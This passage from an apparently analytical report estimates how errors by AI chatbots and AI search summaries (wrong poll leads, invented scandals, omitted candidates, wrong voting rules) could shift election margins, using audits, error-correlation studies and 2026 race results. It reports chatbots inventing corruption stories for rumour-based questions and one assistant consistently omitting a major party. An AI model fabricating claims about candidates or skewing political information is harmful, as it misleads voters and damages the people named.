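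The danger is much greater when a rumour is going round, because Bing Chat invented a story for more than half of the questions that assumed corruption. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model affirmed misleading claims about elections more than 4% of the time, but those claims had received news coverage. If 500 people asked about a local rumour and half of them got an invented story, about 12 would switch their vote, which would move the margin by about 25 votes, or 0.25 points.

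### The same error in an AI summary

In the fourth case, an AI summary above the search results gives everyone who looks up the race the same wrong poll lead. Suppose 60% of a million voters read such summaries, and a quarter of those readers search for who is ahead. Half of those who search believe the figure, and 3% of those who believe it switch candidates. All 2,250 of them switch to the same candidate, so the margin moves by 4,500 votes, or 0.45 percentage points.

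That is 20 times the effect of scattered errors at the starting values, because the audience is three times as large, the share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 100%, and none of the errors cancel each other out.

A better estimate of the audience than 60% is the 37% of voters who could see an AI summary while looking up a candidate. Eddy reports that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes, but most of those summaries have nothing to do with elections. With the 37% audience, and one vote per hundred instead of three, the margin moves by about 925 votes, or 0.09 points.

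Even this assumes that the summary stays wrong the whole time people are searching, but Google's election summaries appeared and disappeared during States United's tests. An error that lasted a week would reach fewer people, though perhaps not many fewer if it was the last week of the campaign.

| Case | Votes moved, starting values | Shift | Votes moved, revised values | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
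| Wrong poll lead, 1,000,000 voters | 112 | 0.02 points | 5 | 0.001 points |
| Party at 6% reported at 4%, 1,000,000 voters | 225 | 0.02 points | 15 | 0.002 points |
| Invented scandal, 10,000 voters | 10 | 0.2 points | 0.1 | 0.003 points |
| Shared wrong poll lead, 1,000,000 voters | 2,250 | 0.45 points | 460 | 0.09 points |

Each shift is a change in the margin between the two leading candidates, except for the party near the threshold, where it is a change in that party's share of the vote.

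### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs with the widest plausible range therefore matter most. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the first case, where the starting values move the margin by 225 votes per million.

| Input | Low value | Shift in the margin | High value | Shift in the margin |
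|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for election information | 8% | 90 votes | 44% | 495 votes |
| Ask who is ahead | 5% | 45 votes | 50% | 450 votes |
| Get a wrong figure | 6% | 45 votes | 75% | 563 votes |
| Believe it | 25% | 113 votes | 90% | 405 votes |
| Votes changed per 100 believers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 225 votes |
| Net direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 450 votes |

Net direction and the effect on each person who believes an error matter most, because either could be close to zero, which would make the total effect close to zero too. The error rate matters next most, because its highest value is more than twelve times its lowest. Better surveys of AI use would help less. Replacing Pew's 8% with the 15% of registered voters who told Caucus AI that they planned to use chatbots for political information would less than double the estimate.

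Setting every input to its high value gives a shift of 0.9 points, but the guesses are very unlikely to all be too low. Suppose five of the inputs could each be up to three times too high or too low. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 243. If the mistakes are independent, some will offset others, and a more realistic factor is 3 to the power of √5, or about 12. The revised estimate of 0.001 points for scattered errors then ranges from roughly 0.0001 to 0.01 points.

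Strategic voting can raise the effect far above three votes per hundred believers. In the three-way race where Ruiz's and Cole's supporters both wanted to stop Hart, Ruiz lost 150 votes for every 1,000 people who believed a wrong answer that swapped the two challengers. Those votes went to Cole rather than Hart, so each changed the margin between Ruiz and Hart by only one. Even so, applying this effect to the first case raises the shift from 225 votes to about 560.

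If a shared AI summary swapped the challengers, the shift would be much larger. With the revised audience of 37% and the other inputs unchanged, about 46,000 people per million would believe the wrong order, and Ruiz would lose almost 7,000 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. This is the largest effect plausible on the evidence in a big electorate. A shift this large is more likely in a mayoral election or a primary than in a presidential race.

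### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose 225 people switch candidates because of wrong answers, and each switch is equally likely to help either candidate. On average the switches cancel out, but chance will usually leave a small surplus on one side. The typical surplus is the square root of the number of switches, which here is 15. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a surplus of 15 moves the margin by 30 votes. If the same error pushed all 225 people toward one candidate, the margin would move by 450.

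The gap between the effects of independent and shared errors widens as the electorate grows. With a hundred million voters, 22,500 people would switch at the same rates. Independent errors would typically leave one candidate with a surplus of only 150 votes, while a shared error would move all 22,500 in one direction. Independent errors are least likely to cancel out in small electorates, where three or four switched votes can easily all favour the same candidate.

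Most errors fall between these extremes, because everyone who uses the same assistant may get the same mistake. If k assistants have equal numbers of users and their errors are unrelated, the typical net direction is 1/√k. Four such assistants would give 0.5, the value in the first case. But users are not evenly split among assistants. According to States United, 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while only about half use any chatbot. If one assistant had 70% of users and three others had 10% each, the typical net direction would be 0.72.

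Different companies' models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

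Asking several assistants and trusting the majority does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

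Multiple-choice tests somewhat exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because a plausible wrong option misleads every model. Questions about polls don't come with a list of options, but an old poll at the top of the search results could also lead every assistant to the same wrong answer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured something closer to predicting an election. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of r, the typical net direction for k equally popular assistants becomes:

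√((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

For four assistants and r = 0.77, this gives a net direction of 0.91 instead of 0.5. But the correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defined an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. A net direction between 0.5 and 0.9 is a fair guess for errors about a single race.

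Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models could therefore make mainly fewer scattered mistakes, which largely cancel out anyway, and keep the shared ones that push voters in the same direction. The total effect should still shrink if the error rate falls faster than the errors' tendency to favor one side grows.

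Assistants can share a source as well as a way of reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that when Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots who was winning a race, all of them commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Betting prices are more current than an old poll, but they measure a candidate's chance of winning, which many readers mistake for a share of the vote. A distorted price would reach users of every assistant at once, though the fake Los Angeles poll barely moved betting prices.

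An audit in Hungary found both kinds of error in ChatGPT. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT and Gemini about three weeks before the April election. Researchers entered the exact policy positions of Tisza, the main challenger to the governing Fidesz party, and asked how closely they matched each party's. ChatGPT gave percentages for many parties, including some that were not standing, but never for Tisza. When the researchers asked for voting advice instead, half of ChatGPT's answers named the Democratic Coalition, which had little chance of reaching the 5% threshold, as a closest match.

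Other mistakes varied at random. Given Fidesz's positions, one answer put the match with the Socialist party at 25–35% and another at 60–70%. Such differences would largely cancel across many users, but leaving out Tisza would always hurt the same party. The tests concerned voting advice, not simple facts, and used only ten repetitions for each set of positions. Gemini also gave Tisza a percentage in 90% of its answers. Still, the tests show that the net direction can be close to 1 for users of one popular assistant.

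### How close are real elections?

Some races in November 2026 were close enough for a small error to matter. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, the Democrat Jake Johnson led the Republican Brad Finstad by 322 votes out of 326,179, or 0.1%, according to The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*. Skinner (2026) reports in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* that the lead was small enough for Finstad to request a recount, which began on November 30.

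At the revised values, scattered errors about who was ahead would have moved the margin there by about three votes. A shared error in an AI summary would have moved it by about 300, slightly less than Johnson's lead. At the starting values, the shared error would have moved almost 1,500 votes and could have decided who won the seat. There is no evidence that voters in the district received such an error.

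State and local races can be closer still. Four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by a single vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). One wrong answer could have decided any of those races, but so could a flat tyre that kept one voter from the polls. In Ohio, officials found uncounted ballots that reversed the result of a state legislative race, so ordinary counting mistakes can also matter more than AI errors.

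Most races are decided by much wider margins. Five of the 435 US House races had margins between 1.76% and 1.97%, according to the unofficial results in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*. The winners' leads ranged from 4,423 votes in Arkansas to 6,504 in Michigan. Even a shared error that moved the margin by 0.7 points would not have changed the winner in any of these five races.

These five races also give a rough idea of how often an error of a given size would change a winner. They fall within a band about 0.2 points wide, so if close races are spread evenly, about 24 House races fall within each percentage point. An error can change the winner only if it is larger than the lead and favours the candidate who would otherwise have lost, which is true half the time if its direction is random. The expected number of changed seats is then:

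24 × shift in points × 0.5

By this estimate, scattered errors of 0.001 points in every district would change about one House seat every 80 elections, or 160 years. A shared error of 0.09 points in every district would change about one seat per election. But different districts have different polls, so a separate shared error in all 435 is implausible. If one district in 20 had a shared error of that size, about one seat would change every 18 elections. These figures are based on a count of five races, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two even if the size of the shift is right.

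National elections may be somewhat closer on average. Epstein and Robertson report that nearly a quarter have margins under 3%, or about 8% for each percentage point of margin. At that rate, a shared error of 0.09 points would change the winner of about one national election in 260, and an error of 0.45 points would change about one in 50.

Even in a close race, some types of error could affect too few votes to change the result. In Colorado's 3rd district, the Republican won by 6,308 votes, while a Libertarian and an unaffiliated candidate received 10,895 between them. If AI answers had left out both minor candidates and they had lost 5% of those votes as a result, the Republican's lead would have shrunk by only about 545 votes, even if all of them had gone to the Democrat.

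### Ranking the types of error

The table ranks the errors by how far they could shift the margin of a single race in a bad case. For most of them, the bad case is an AI summary that gives the same mistake to 9% of voters, half of whom believe it. The estimate for the invented scandal assumes a local rumour. The missing candidate is Lind, the late entrant whom the assistant left out of half its answers.

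| Type of error | Voters who get it | Votes changed per 100 believers | Net direction | Chance of correction | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of challengers in a three-way race | 9% | 15 | 1 | Low in primaries and local races | 0.7 points |
| Invented scandal about a local candidate | 2.5% | 10 | 1 | Low | 0.25 points |
| Wrong lead in a two-candidate race | 9% | 1 | 1 | High in national races | 0.09 points |
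| False claim about a well-known candidate | 9% | 0.5 | 1 | Fairly high | 0.05 points |
| Missing candidate | 4% | 5 | 0.2 between the leaders | Moderate, but often only at the ballot | 0.04 points |
| Party wrongly reported below the threshold | 9% of its supporters | 10 | 1 | High if polls are frequent | 0.03 points of its vote |
| Wrong voting date or rule | 9% | 5 lost votes | 0.04 | High for dates, lower for rules | 0.01 points |

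In the missing-candidate example, the votes are per hundred people who get the incomplete list, because the example already allows for those who hear of Lind elsewhere.

The ranking would be different if it counted how often each error occurs. Leaving out candidates is the most common error in recent audits, but it rarely affects the contest between the leaders. Invented scandals are much rarer and do more damage to the person they name. Wrongly reporting that a party is below the threshold ranks low in the table because it barely changes the party's vote, but it is the only error here that can make a party lose several seats by losing a few votes.

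Wrong dates and rules shift the result least because the two sides usually lose almost the same number of votes. In the bad case, about 2,300 people per million would still lose their vote, far more than the number who switch because of a wrong poll lead. If 70% of them supported the same candidate, the shift would rise to 0.09 points, as large as the effect of a shared error about who is ahead.
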